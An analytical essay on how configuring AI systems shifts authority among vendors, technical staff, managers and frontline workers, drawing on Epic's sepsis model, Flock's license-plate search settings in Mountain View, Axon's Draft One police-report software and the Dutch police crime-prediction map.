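# Who gains authority when organizations configure AI systems

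## What configuring an AI system involves and how authority is judged

Configuring an AI system means deciding how it will behave in one organization: which version of the model runs, what instructions and data it receives, how high a score must be to trigger an alert, and who may depart from its advice. The vendor, which builds or supplies the system, makes some of these choices before the sale. The organization that deploys it, such as a hospital, police force or company, makes the rest, often delegating them to its IT staff or a committee. Each choice determines part of how other people work, and scholars disagree about whose authority grows as a result.

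Sepsis alerts in American hospitals are a well-documented example of configuration. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt antibiotics lower the death rate. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, offers a model within them that scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A score above a set threshold triggers an alert prompting the clinician to consider treatment. Epic recommends 25 as a starting point for evaluation, but each health system picks its own threshold, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They studied 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area during which the model ran without clinicians seeing its scores. At a threshold of 25, it would have flagged 62% of sepsis cases, with six false alerts for every true one. The ratio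 was about 24 to one when each score was counted separately, which is closer to how a clinician on shift would encounter the alerts.

Whoever raises or lowers that number changes the daily work of every nurse and physician on the wards, including those who had no part in the decision, and changes which patients are checked early.

### The layers of configuration

Training is the first layer of configuration, and it includes choosing the prediction target, the event that the system will forecast. A team at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto set out to predict which heart patients would die or receive a transplant, but noticed that every transplant recipient had already been on a waiting list, so clinicians would have learned nothing new from the forecast. The team changed the target to death or joining the waiting list, as Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025) recount in *A roadmap to implementing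 machine learning in healthcare*. Settings in later layers cannot correct a badly chosen target. For language models, this first layer also includes alignment training, in which the vendor trains a model toward chosen behavior and values before release.

The next choice is which version of the model to run. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018 and a quite different one in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two in four health systems and found that the newer one performed better at every threshold and every site. Yet by Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals ran the new version, while more than 100 organizations still ran the old one. The new version can also be fine-tuned locally, with its parameters re-estimated from a hospital's own past patients,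 so two hospitals that both use Epic's sepsis model can be running rather different models.

A language model also has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives before any user's message. The prompt is ordinary text, so an administrator can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. But vendors commonly rank their own rules above the deploying organization's, and the organization's above the user's. *From principles to practice* (Liu, Chen and Ko, 2026), a paper from Chi Mei Medical Center in Taiwan, argues that hospitals should specify the prompt version alongside the model version. That seems right, since changing one line can alter every draft note the system writes.

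Configuring an alert system includes setting the threshold, discussed below, and routing the alerts, which determines whose work they interrupt. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* describes a hospital workflow in which the alert goes to the assigned nurse, the nurse informs the physician, and the physician records on a form whether sepsis is ruled out. Many hospitals also let staff mute alerts for a time. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the model's ability to separate patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They think the likely explanation is that early false alarms silenced later alerts for patients who were about to fall ill.

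Data access and permissions determine what the system can read and write. Epic's first model used antibiotics as an input, which Wong and colleagues list among the possible reasons for its poor results. A clinician who orders antibiotics often already suspects infection. Data access also limits what anyone can check. The Toronto hospital's records hold no data on race or ethnicity, so its team can compare a model's performance by sex, age group or neighborhood income, but not directly by race.

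A default is the setting that applies unless someone changes it, and a vendor's recommendation works in much the same way. Epic advised hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet. The four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues followed that advice, which removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of their sepsis cases from the evaluation.

Logs determine how much of a system's configuration history people can reconstruct. Without them, a changed threshold leaves little trace except a different number of alerts. The Toronto team stores each approved configuration in a version-controlled repository and computes nightly measures of drift in the model's inputs and predictions.

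Override rules, which come last, determine who may depart from the system's recommendation and whether that person must give a reason or leave a record.

Products and contracts vary, but the usual division of control looks roughly like this:

| Layer | Who can usually change it | Who can see that it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Training and prediction target | The vendor, or in-house data scientists | The developers; others only through release notes or their own tests |
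| Model version | The vendor; the organization's IT staff where they control installation | IT staff |
| System prompt | The organization's administrators, within the vendor's rules | Administrators |
| Threshold and alert routing | IT staff or analysts, after managers or a clinical committee decide | People with access to the settings; frontline staff notice more or fewer alerts |
| Data access and permissions | IT and security staff | IT staff and auditors |
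| Defaults | The vendor at first, administrators later | Administrators who compare the settings with the vendor's documentation |
| Logging | Administrators, within what the product can record | IT staff and auditors |
| Override rules | Managers and committees, with IT staff building them into the screens | Frontline staff, who meet them in daily work |

In this pattern, the frontline experts who handle cases, such as nurses, patrol officers or salespeople, don't directly change any of the layers unless they sit on the committee, though they can notice changes in two of them.

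### Formal and real authority

One person can have the right to change a setting while another controls it in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), provides the standard terms for this distinction. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions, which the paper argues depends on who has the relevant information.

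Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must choose one project from several. Each can spend effort to learn what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. A superior who has learned the facts picks her own favorite. One who has not will approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing blind could land her with something much worse. Her expected payoff is

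E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g(E)

where B is her profit from the project she likes best, α (a number between 0 and 1) measures how well the subordinate's favorite serves her, and g(E) is the cost of informing herself. The middle term covers the cases in which she approves his proposal. They arise with probability (1 − E) × e, and in them he decides although he has no right to decide anything. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a hospital committee masters the facts behind one proposed setting in five, while the analyst who drafts the proposals masters nine in ten. The analyst's choice then prevails 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time.

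Aghion and Tirole also show that a subordinate gains authority when his superior is overloaded, since she then learns little about each matter in her charge. He gains authority too when decisions are urgent, or when the power to intervene is split among several superiors who must all agree. A committee that approves AI settings between its members' other duties could easily meet all of these conditions. But the subordinate's position is fragile, because the superior can reverse him as soon as she is well informed, and she has reason to defer only while their aims are reasonably close.

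AI complicates judgments of authority because a proposal may come from a machine. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, point out that a system's outputs can gain authority through delegation and organizational rules, even though the system doesn't understand its role as a human would. A nurse who acts on a score because the protocol requires it is, in practice, deferring to the people who configured the score and wrote the protocol. To show that a group has gained authority, one therefore has to know whose proposals are approved and whether anyone on the ward departs from the result, as well as who signs off on the settings.

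### From street-level to system-level discretion

Public administration has a parallel debate about discretion, the room a person has to decide a case by their own judgment. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied teachers, police officers, social workers and other public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over them. Police officers, for example, decide whom to arrest and whose behavior to overlook. Lawmakers and senior officials set the broad rules, such as benefit levels and eligibility categories, but Lipsky argued that the thousands of small decisions these employees make add up to the agency's policy in important respects.

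Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, later described how computers moved that discretion elsewhere, following the Dutch student-grant office over several decades. Its officials once knew many of their applicants and judged each case on its own facts, sometimes capriciously. One department head saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could pay for his own education. The office began to mechanize in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s it had become what Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucracy, in which officials did little more than accept or reject the decision the computer proposed. From the late 1990s even the clerks who typed in the forms were disappearing. In the resulting system-level bureaucracy, the remaining staff mostly built and maintained systems or answered questions.

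Speeding fines changed in the same way. A patrol officer could once let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. After the law changed in 1990, cameras and a central computer issued fixed fines, and drivers could no longer get a reduction for a missing sign.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion survived this change but moved to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who defined vague legal terms and turned them into decision trees. They regard this group as the new equivalent of street-level officials. The group's interpretation of the rules on student travel expenses, for example, stayed in the software until an administrative court rejected it.

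The argument is explicitly limited to large agencies that process routine cases under detailed law, and the authors leave open whether nursing or policing would follow. Later evidence from the police suggests a partial shift. Fest, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police*, interviewed 21 people who work with data and algorithms in the Netherlands Police. Their decisions can include the score at which a person counts as low, medium or high risk, which is system-level discretion. But the force used no decision-making system without human control, and officers on the street kept significant discretion. In hospitals and police forces, both kinds of discretion probably exist side by side, and the dispute is over how much each matters.

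### Why a threshold is a value judgment

A threshold looks like a technical setting. In fact it encodes a view about which mistakes are worse, and a short derivation shows how.

Let p be the probability that a patient has the condition. An alert is a mistake if the patient is healthy, which happens with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm. Silence is a mistake if the patient is ill, so its expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a missed case. Alerting is the cheaper course when (1 − p) × C_FP is smaller than p × C_FN, that is, when

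p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is r times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + r). A threshold of 0.5 implies that the two errors are equally bad, and a threshold of 0.1 implies that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The patient data don't determine r, so someone has to choose it, either directly or by choosing a threshold.

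The rule assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example in which a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm, so the right threshold is one third. An overconfident model outputs 0.229 for a patient whose true risk is 0.40, which puts the patient below the threshold when the true risk is above it. Epic's sepsis score is not a probability, so nobody can read a cost ratio directly from a score of 25. The score's meaning also varies between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 in one health system and at 37 in another.

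The formula also assumes that correct decisions involve no harm. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, relax this assumption for a model that estimates the risk of ovarian cancer before surgery. They measure harm as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a detected one and 5 for an unneeded operation. Catching a cancer therefore reduces harm by 95 − 15 = 80, sixteen times the harm of a false alarm, and the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. A statistician who minimized the number of wrong classifications would have picked 31%, which catches 88% of the cancers in their data instead of 98%. That method rests on an unstated value judgment that a missed cancer is no worse than an unneeded operation. Wynants and colleagues add that physicians tend to value outcomes differently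 from patients, and that false alarms do more harm when waiting lists are long because they delay care for people who need it.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) makes the choice explicit for a system that considers whether a donated kidney should stay in the regular order of allocation or leave it. The paper evaluates seven cost ratios fixed in advance, from 0.1 to 9. Raising the ratio across that range lowers the threshold from about 0.91 to 0.10 without changing the model.

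In an invented example of how such a choice affects a ward, a model with two possible settings screens 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis that it does not flag.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 80% | 96% |
| Cases caught | 40 | 25 |
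| Cases missed | 10 | 25 |
| False alarms | 190 | 38 |

Setting A catches 15 more cases than setting B but raises 152 more false alarms, about ten for each extra case. Whoever chooses between them is deciding whether catching one more case is worth about ten more false alarms.

The two settings harm different people. False alarms take up nurses' and physicians' time and attention, and they lead to healthy patients receiving tests or antibiotics they don't need. Setting B makes the ward quieter but harms the 15 additional patients it misses. The person who picks the setting may belong to none of these groups.

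A threshold can also move work from one group of staff to another. At the Toronto hospital, the data team gives clinicians a table of the alerts and misses each possible threshold would produce, and the clinicians choose one. Yan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model that predicts death and might prompt a call to palliative care specialists. A strict threshold produces about 7 alerts a month and misses 166 of 205 cases over ten months, while a looser one produces about 49 alerts a month and misses 51. If specialists are scarce, the ward team can use the looser threshold and screen the alerts before calling anyone, which reduces the specialists' work but adds to its own.

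In the dialysis unit at Chi Mei Medical Center, the risk score clinicians see on the screen differs from the one the model produces. The hospital's system predicts whether a patient's systolic blood pressure will fall below 90 within the next hour of dialysis. Its operating threshold is 0.35511, chosen to balance sensitivity and specificity, which were both 0.858 on test data. Liu and colleagues report that the developers rescaled the output for the clinicians' dashboard so that 0.35511 appears as 0.50.

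Rescaling fixes the boundary at 0.50, which makes the display easier to read, and clinicians can still override the alert. But readers may take 0.50 to mean even odds. If the model's probabilities are accurate, a patient at the boundary has a risk of about 36%, and using that threshold implies that a missed pressure drop is roughly 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. Rescaling could also hide a later change. If someone lowered the true threshold to 0.30 and rescaled again, the boundary on the screen would still be 0.50, and the only sign at the bedside would be more warnings.

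### Four views of who gains

One view holds that vendors gain the most authority, because they train the model, set its defaults and decide which settings customers can change. A second view is that technical staff, the employees who build, set up, maintain or interpret the system, gain the most because others tend to approve what only these staff understand. A third is that managers gain the most, because they choose the system and its goals and can use it to direct work they once had to leave to other people's judgment. A fourth is that frontline experts keep or increase their power, because they know the case, can override or ignore the output, and have knowledge without which the system works badly.

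## The case that vendors gain most

Vendors choose a system's options and defaults before a hospital committee or a police chief sees it. Customers then choose from those options. When they leave a setting unchanged, the vendor's default becomes local policy in an organization that may never have discussed it.

The vendor keeps its influence after the sale because it issues the updates and may be the only party with full records of how the system behaves. A customer that objects can complain or leave, but leaving a large system means moving data, rebuilding connections to other software and retraining staff.

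In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the customer has formal authority, but the vendor, like the subordinate in their model, has the information. The vendor may be in an even stronger position than that subordinate, because a manager can order an employee to explain a setting, while a customer often gets only the documentation the vendor chooses to share. A vendor with hundreds of customers can also compare their cases, but each customer mostly knows its own.

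### How Epic defined sepsis

Epic's first sepsis model shows how much a vendor can decide before a hospital makes any choice. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the model was a regression formula with fixed coefficients, so a hospital could pick a threshold but could not retrain the model on its own patients.

To build its sepsis model, Epic needed past sepsis cases and the time each one began. It identified the cases from billing codes and dated each to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Malcom, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, reports two objections from Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan researcher whose team tested the model in 2021. Billing practices differ between hospitals and services, so the codes are a poor guide to who had sepsis. Clinicians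 also miss cases. A model built this way learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it, so it is of limited use to a clinician who wants a warning.

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of such a model by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If one patient developed sepsis and another did not, the AUROC is the probability that the model gave the first a higher score. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83. Singh's team found an AUROC of 0.63 when they examined close to 40,000 hospital stays, used a definition of sepsis nearer to that of federal health agencies, and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and when it did, the patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis during the rest of the stay.

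A later study of 77,000 patients at the same hospital measured how much the timing mattered. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole stay. That fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only scores from before the first order for a blood culture. The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reflected clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

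Singh said the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently, but he did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong. The difference in definitions matters more to the question of authority than an error would have, because Epic's definition determined what counted as a good prediction in hundreds of hospitals, and the people treating the patients had no setting to change it.

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, compared Epic's figures with outside tests more broadly. They found 22 studies covering 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients. For the five tools with more than one outside study, the AUROCs were:

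| Epic tool | Epic's figure | Outside studies, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The sepsis figure comes from only three of the studies, though they cover 11 sites and 922,754 patients, and the figures for individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Patel and colleagues list ordinary explanations for the gaps, such as differences between the patients in the training data and those elsewhere, and note that other vendors' models have the same problems, so the gaps don't show that Epic misled anyone. But a hospital deciding whether to switch on the sepsis model in 2018 had Epic's number and no published outside test to compare it with. Epic's documentation for these models is also available only to people with institutional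 access.

An Epic spokesperson replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the pooled studies tested first-generation models, that hospitals can tune the current sepsis model to their own patients, and that Epic already advises customers to validate its tools locally. The evidence mostly supports this reply. In the study the spokesperson cited, Wong and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 hospital visits, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reports for the second version. Epic also changed the model's target by training the second version on Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that combines suspected infection with signs of organ failure.

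The new version therefore gives hospitals some control over the training layer, but how much of it they can use depends on their size. Epic recommends tuning the model on at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits, which is seven years of records for a hospital with 5,000 visits a year. All four health systems in the study had tuned the model before using it, so the study did not measure how it performs untuned. Staff would still have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. The researchers, who work at large academic centers, learned Epic's own accuracy figures from two of its employees in a video meeting. A small hospital without a research team is probably still in much the same position as a customer of the first version.

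### Why hospitals choose Epic's AI anyway

Weak results for one product might have sent customers elsewhere. Most Epic hospitals instead went on to take more AI from the company. Wachter, in *Damn it, they’re good*, cites a 2025 study from the journal *Health Affairs* in which 79% of hospitals that were implementing AI chose tools from their record vendor, much like the 80% of predictive AI users in the federal figures that Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Are hospitals actually using AI?*

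Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, attributes the preference to convenience and trust. Epic's tools work inside the record from the day a hospital switches them on. IT staff avoid dozens of sales pitches, and nobody doubts that Epic will still exist in five years. An administrator at one large health system told him that the system would take a B-grade tool from Epic over an A-minus tool from another company. Wachter's account warrants some caution because he advises three companies that may compete with Epic, though he also says Epic won its position by having the best product.

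A survey of 112 executives at health systems that use Epic also suggests that vendors gain authority. According to Fierce Healthcare's *The AI boom could boost Epic's position, health system execs say*, 71% called their organization "Epic-first", and 48% said that "good enough" capabilities sway them toward Epic. About half would choose an outside product only if it offered significantly better returns. Redesign Health, the firm behind the survey, invests in health startups, and its figures cover only health systems that had already committed to Epic.

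Epic can also change the market its customers choose from. Wachter says that Epic first offered AI note-taking through two partners, Microsoft and the startup Abridge, and invested in Abridge. In 2025 Epic announced its own note-taking tool, which it released the following February. He adds that Epic typically announces products six to twelve months before they are ready, and that many customers wait for them.

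The national picture is more mixed. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals, which could name several sources for their AI:

| Source of AI in 2025 | Hospitals using predictive AI | Hospitals using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Record vendor | 74% | 61% |
| Another company | 68% | 85% |
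| Built or adapted in-house | 55% | 29% |

The record vendor's lead disappears for generative AI overall, which often needs less of the structured data in the record, but remains strong for tasks inside the record. Of the hospitals that use AI to write messages to patients in the record's own portal, 77% rely solely on the record vendor, whereas 83% of hospitals with a patient-facing chatbot get it solely from other sources. After adjusting for size, finances and other characteristics, Richwine and colleagues found that Epic's customers were 39 percentage points more likely than other hospitals to get predictive AI from their record vendor and 42 points more likely to get generative AI from it. The survey doesn't show how many tools came from each source or how much they matter to care, so it can't establish how much authority Epic has. It suggests, though, that a vendor's authority is greatest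 over work that people do inside its own product.

### The search settings in Mountain View

In Mountain View, California, the dispute was over who could search the city's license plate data. In May 2024 the city council approved a contract with Flock Safety, a company that installs and runs cameras that photograph passing cars and read their plates. State law bars police from sharing this data with agencies outside California. The city's policy was stricter and required the police chief or his designee to approve every agency that received access. According to the City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026), the police worked with Flock at the start to build these limits into the system.

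The first camera went live on August 14, 2024, with a nationwide search setting turned on. The city says Flock enabled the setting without the police department's permission or knowledge. Until November, agencies across the country could include that camera in their searches, and several federal agencies did, including offices of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. Police Chief Mike Canfield told the Mountain View Voice, a local news outlet, that Flock did not notify the city when the setting was turned on or off.

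A second setting, for statewide searches, was active far longer, from the start of the program until January 5, 2026. By the city's count, it exposed 29 of the 30 cameras to California agencies that the department had never approved. The department had granted access to roughly 75 agencies, but the Voice found that more than 250 others had also searched the data, about 600,000 times between December 2024 and December 2025.

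The department audited the system regularly during this time but looked mainly at its own officers' searches. In July 2025 the Mountain View Voice filed a public records request, which Canfield said helped prompt a deeper review that uncovered both settings. The police immediately turned off statewide search, and the city disclosed the problem at the end of January. On February 2 Canfield shut down all 30 cameras until the council could discuss the program. He said he had lost confidence in the vendor and that his assurances to residents had not matched how Flock's system worked, the Voice reported that day.

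Flock has said little publicly. A spokesperson told the Voice that the company valued the relationship and would discuss the concerns directly with the chief. After the shutdown, she said Flock was working with the city to resolve them and looked forward to resuming a "successful partnership". According to the city, Flock also assured it that the company had improved its systems and no longer enabled sharing outside California. Flock did not dispute the city's version in any of these statements, but it also did not explain who turned on the settings or why. The public explanation therefore comes almost entirely from the city, which had its own reasons to blame the vendor.

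The nationwide setting is the clearer evidence for the vendor view. If the city is right, Flock overrode an explicit policy on a matter that state law also covered, and the department could not object because it did not know. Flock kept no records for those months showing whether the searches returned any of Mountain View's data, so the city may never find out. The statewide setting is more ambiguous evidence. The department was able to turn it off as soon as it noticed, and a check of the settings in 2024 might have revealed it. For 17 months the police had formal authority over access and apparently the means to enforce it, but nobody in the department knew what the setting was.

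### The safeguards in Draft One

Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to police forces, gives its customers a longer list of choices. Its Draft One software uses a language model to write the narrative part of a police report from the audio of an officer's body camera. The officer then edits the draft and signs for it. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) sets out what a department's administrators can change:

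| Safeguard | What administrators can do |
|---|---|
| No drafts for felonies or incidents with an arrest | On by default. They can lift either ban, or add bans for lesser charges and 12 types of incident |
| Absurd sentences that the officer must find and delete, such as one about a spy network of squirrels | Turn on or leave off |
| Minimum editing, from 10% to 40% of the words | Leave off, recommend or enforce |
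| Header or footer, which can disclose the use of AI | Turn on or leave off. Officers can delete the text from a draft |
| Signed statement that the officer has reviewed the draft | Reword |
| Storage of the original AI draft | Off by default. They can turn it on |

A department can make Draft One strict or lax, but Axon decides the details of each safeguard, and some are weak. Moving words around counts as editing, so an officer could meet the minimum editing requirement without correcting anything. An officer can also get around a ban by relabeling the incident, although the audit log records the change.

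Critics cared more about what the software saved. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, requested records from dozens of police agencies in 2025 and found that Draft One kept neither its first draft nor the later versions. Once an officer had pasted the text into a report and closed the window, nobody could establish which sentences the AI had written. If a report contained a false statement, the officer could blame the software, and a defense lawyer would have no record to check that claim against.

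Axon defended this as a deliberate choice. A senior product manager said at a public discussion that the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers or for attorneys' offices. A colleague added that police who write in a word processor don't have to save every draft either. EFF answered that a word processor records one person's work, while a Draft One report combines text from two sources. On the logic alone, I think EFF has the stronger argument, because the original AI draft would show what the officer accepted from a machine, while an officer's own discarded draft shows only how the officer's wording changed.

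Departments' own choices affected how easily they could identify AI-written reports. According to EFF's companion guide to requesting the records, police in Frederick, Colorado, could identify theirs while an automatic disclosure was on, but not after they turned it off. They then had to ask Axon, which had been tracking the reports internally and sent them a spreadsheet. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required the disclosure and found more than 3,000 such reports with a keyword search.

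Axon has since closed part of this gap. Its current guide describes a department-wide report on Draft One use and an option to keep original drafts, which the company scheduled for December 2025 in response to new legislation. Axon says it left the option off by default so that departments would not store drafts before updating their own retention rules. That is a reasonable explanation, but a department with no view on the matter still keeps no drafts. Before the option existed, even a department that wanted to keep them had no setting for it. Administrators had authority over how officers used Draft One, but Axon decided what evidence of that use would be kept.

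### What it costs to leave

Customers can leave their vendors. Canfield turned off an entire camera network in a day, and the city began assessing other vendors. A sensible vendor will therefore try not to provoke its customers, which may be why Flock promised changes. On this view, the vendor has authority only until the customer takes it back, like Aghion and Tirole's subordinate.

But Mountain View's decision meant giving up cameras that Canfield called essential and credited with helping to investigate burglaries and a reported kidnapping. The shutdown also could not undo the searches that other agencies had already made. And the city was in an unusually good position to leave, because its program was a 30-camera pilot and other police work could continue without it.

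A hospital can turn off a sepsis model almost as easily, but it may have come to rely on the alerts. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of Epic's model without showing clinicians the scores, but they could not because the hospitals depended on the models for patient care.

Replacing the record system itself is much harder. Epic held 43.7% of the American acute-care hospital market in 2025, about twice the share of its nearest rival, according to TechTarget's *Health systems delay EHR purchases amid uncertainty, rising AI investment*. Only two health systems with more than ten hospitals made an organization-wide decision to buy a record system that year, and both chose Epic. A large hospital system's threat to leave its vendor over a disappointing AI tool is therefore not very credible.

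Buying individual tools elsewhere is more realistic, as the figures for generative AI show, and health systems may be growing less willing to wait for their record vendors. In a survey of more than 60 technology leaders at health systems, 74% named reliance on their record vendor as an obstacle to their AI plans, Fierce Healthcare reports in *Reliance on EHR vendors' tech roadmap slows down AI progress*. The share willing to wait 18 months for the vendor's version of a feature fell from 52% in 2025 to 22%, according to HIT Consultant. Qventus, which ran the survey, sells AI to hospitals and benefits from that conclusion. A hospital that buys elsewhere also has to accept the new vendor's defaults, so competition weakens Epic's position but doesn't necessarily give the hospital more say.

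Hospitals could avoid vendor control by building AI in-house. Michael Hasselberg, an executive at Nebraska Medicine, says in Axios' *Health tech startups grapple with EHRs' embrace of AI* (2026) that this "has never been easier" for health systems with their own data scientists and engineers. Many hospitals lack such staff. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals belonging to a larger system were 43 percentage points more likely than independent ones to build predictive AI themselves, and hospitals with the highest operating margins were 15 points more likely than the rest. They also think that most "self-developed" AI consists of commercial models that hospitals have modified, for example by writing their own prompts. In that case, a vendor still controls the layers underneath.

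The vendor view is therefore most convincing for small and independent hospitals, and for any customer that doesn't inspect its own settings. A large health system can test what it buys and build some of what it needs, but its executives and physicians usually depend on data scientists and IT staff to do that work.

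## The case that technical staff gain most

A police chief or ward manager who can't interpret a model has to rely on someone else to explain what it does. That person may have built the system, may control its settings, or may be a colleague who turns its output into advice. On this view, the manager keeps formal authority but technical staff gain real authority, as the informed subordinate does in Aghion and Tirole's model.

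Frontline experts depend on technical staff too. A nurse can judge an alert against the patient in front of her, but she usually can't tell whether a run of bad alerts comes from a low threshold, an outdated model or a fault in the data. Bovens and Zouridis expected system designers to inherit the discretion that street-level officials lost. A long study of the Dutch police supports part of this argument, although the people who gained the most influence there were not system designers.

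### A crime map for the Dutch police

*Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) describes the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which national police managers wanted so they could send patrols where crimes such as burglary, car theft and robbery were most likely. The managers had it built in-house instead of buying the American product PredPol, so that sensitive data would stay inside the force and the police could choose the variables. Three data scientists began the work in 2012. Their lead developer, called Dennis in the study, had previously mined data for the marketing industry.

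CAS divided the country into squares of 125 by 125 meters. For each square, the team assembled 76 lines of data covering three years, about one line for every two weeks. Each line held 47 predictive variables and recorded whether the crime in question had happened in that two-week period. Nineteen of the variables described the residents and housing, such as the number of one-parent households and the average house price, and 28 described crime, such as the time since the last burglary.

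The model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each variable by a weight learned from past data, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

The x's are the variables and the b's are the weights. Each week the software rebuilt the model and drew a new map. A square appeared on the map only if its probability passed a threshold, and further thresholds set how dark it was. Someone looking at a blank square could not tell whether its probability was very low or just under the threshold.

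Waardenburg studied the system at a police station in a large Dutch city from October 2016 to April 2019. She observed the station's intelligence officers for 565 hours, did some of their work herself, and interviewed 33 people, including data scientists, police managers and patrol officers. She published the study with Huysman and Sergeeva in 2022 as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*.

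### How the intelligence officers gained influence

Dennis doubted that the police would study the map themselves. *Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), an early report from the same fieldwork, quotes him describing them as "very eager to act and not very eager to think". The force therefore needed go-betweens, and it chose the back-office staff who searched police databases on request. Their job had low status and required no knowledge of technology or police work. The data scientists expected these intelligence officers to find out why a crime was likely in a given place, but saw no need to teach them how the model worked.

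At first the officers were what Waardenburg calls messengers. To prepare a weekly overview, they opened a menu for each of the week's 42 four-hour blocks and repeated this for four types of crime, making 168 selections. They typed every prediction into a Word document because they feared leaving out one that might come true. The managers found the lists too long and gave them little attention.

The officers wanted to know why a square turned red so they could write something more useful. One of them, Fred, explained that the right response depended on the reason. Patrols could drive through the area if a square was red because of many past burglaries, but if it was red because the residents were wealthy, it made more sense to warn them to improve their locks. His colleague Wendy said that even the top three reasons would help. The data scientists replied that the algorithm could not easily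 show this, and sent a list of the variables.

The officers then searched the police records for explanations. People who come home to a burgled house can report only a range of times, such as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. The officers thought CAS often predicted burglaries in the morning because the data scientists had used the start of that range as the time of the crime. If they were right, patrols could have been going out hours too early. The officers suggested another method, but the data scientists insisted that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method".

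The officers made more progress with the police managers, who wanted short documents that named suspects if possible. They cut the list from an average of 28 timeframes to five and from 56 locations to two. They deleted predictions that made no sense to them, such as burglaries when none had happened the week before. They added details to the rest, such as outdated locks, a nearby rehabilitation center for ex-convicts, or people with a record of crime in the area. Waardenburg calls this role "interpreter."

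The data scientists had deliberately kept data about individuals out of CAS to prevent profiling. Intelligence officers reversed that choice when they added suspects. One officer, Joey, described looking up whether the same suspect was behind a recurring prediction so that he could attach a name and a picture. The managers had asked for this, and the officers had the database access to provide it.

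Burglaries at the station fell by 47% in a year, and the station won a national award. The managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. Waardenburg notes that the fall could have had other causes, such as criminals moving to cybercrime, and a single station's figures can't show how much each cause contributed. The award still raised the officers' standing. Managers invited the officers to regular management meetings and set aside about 20 minutes at the start for their advice.

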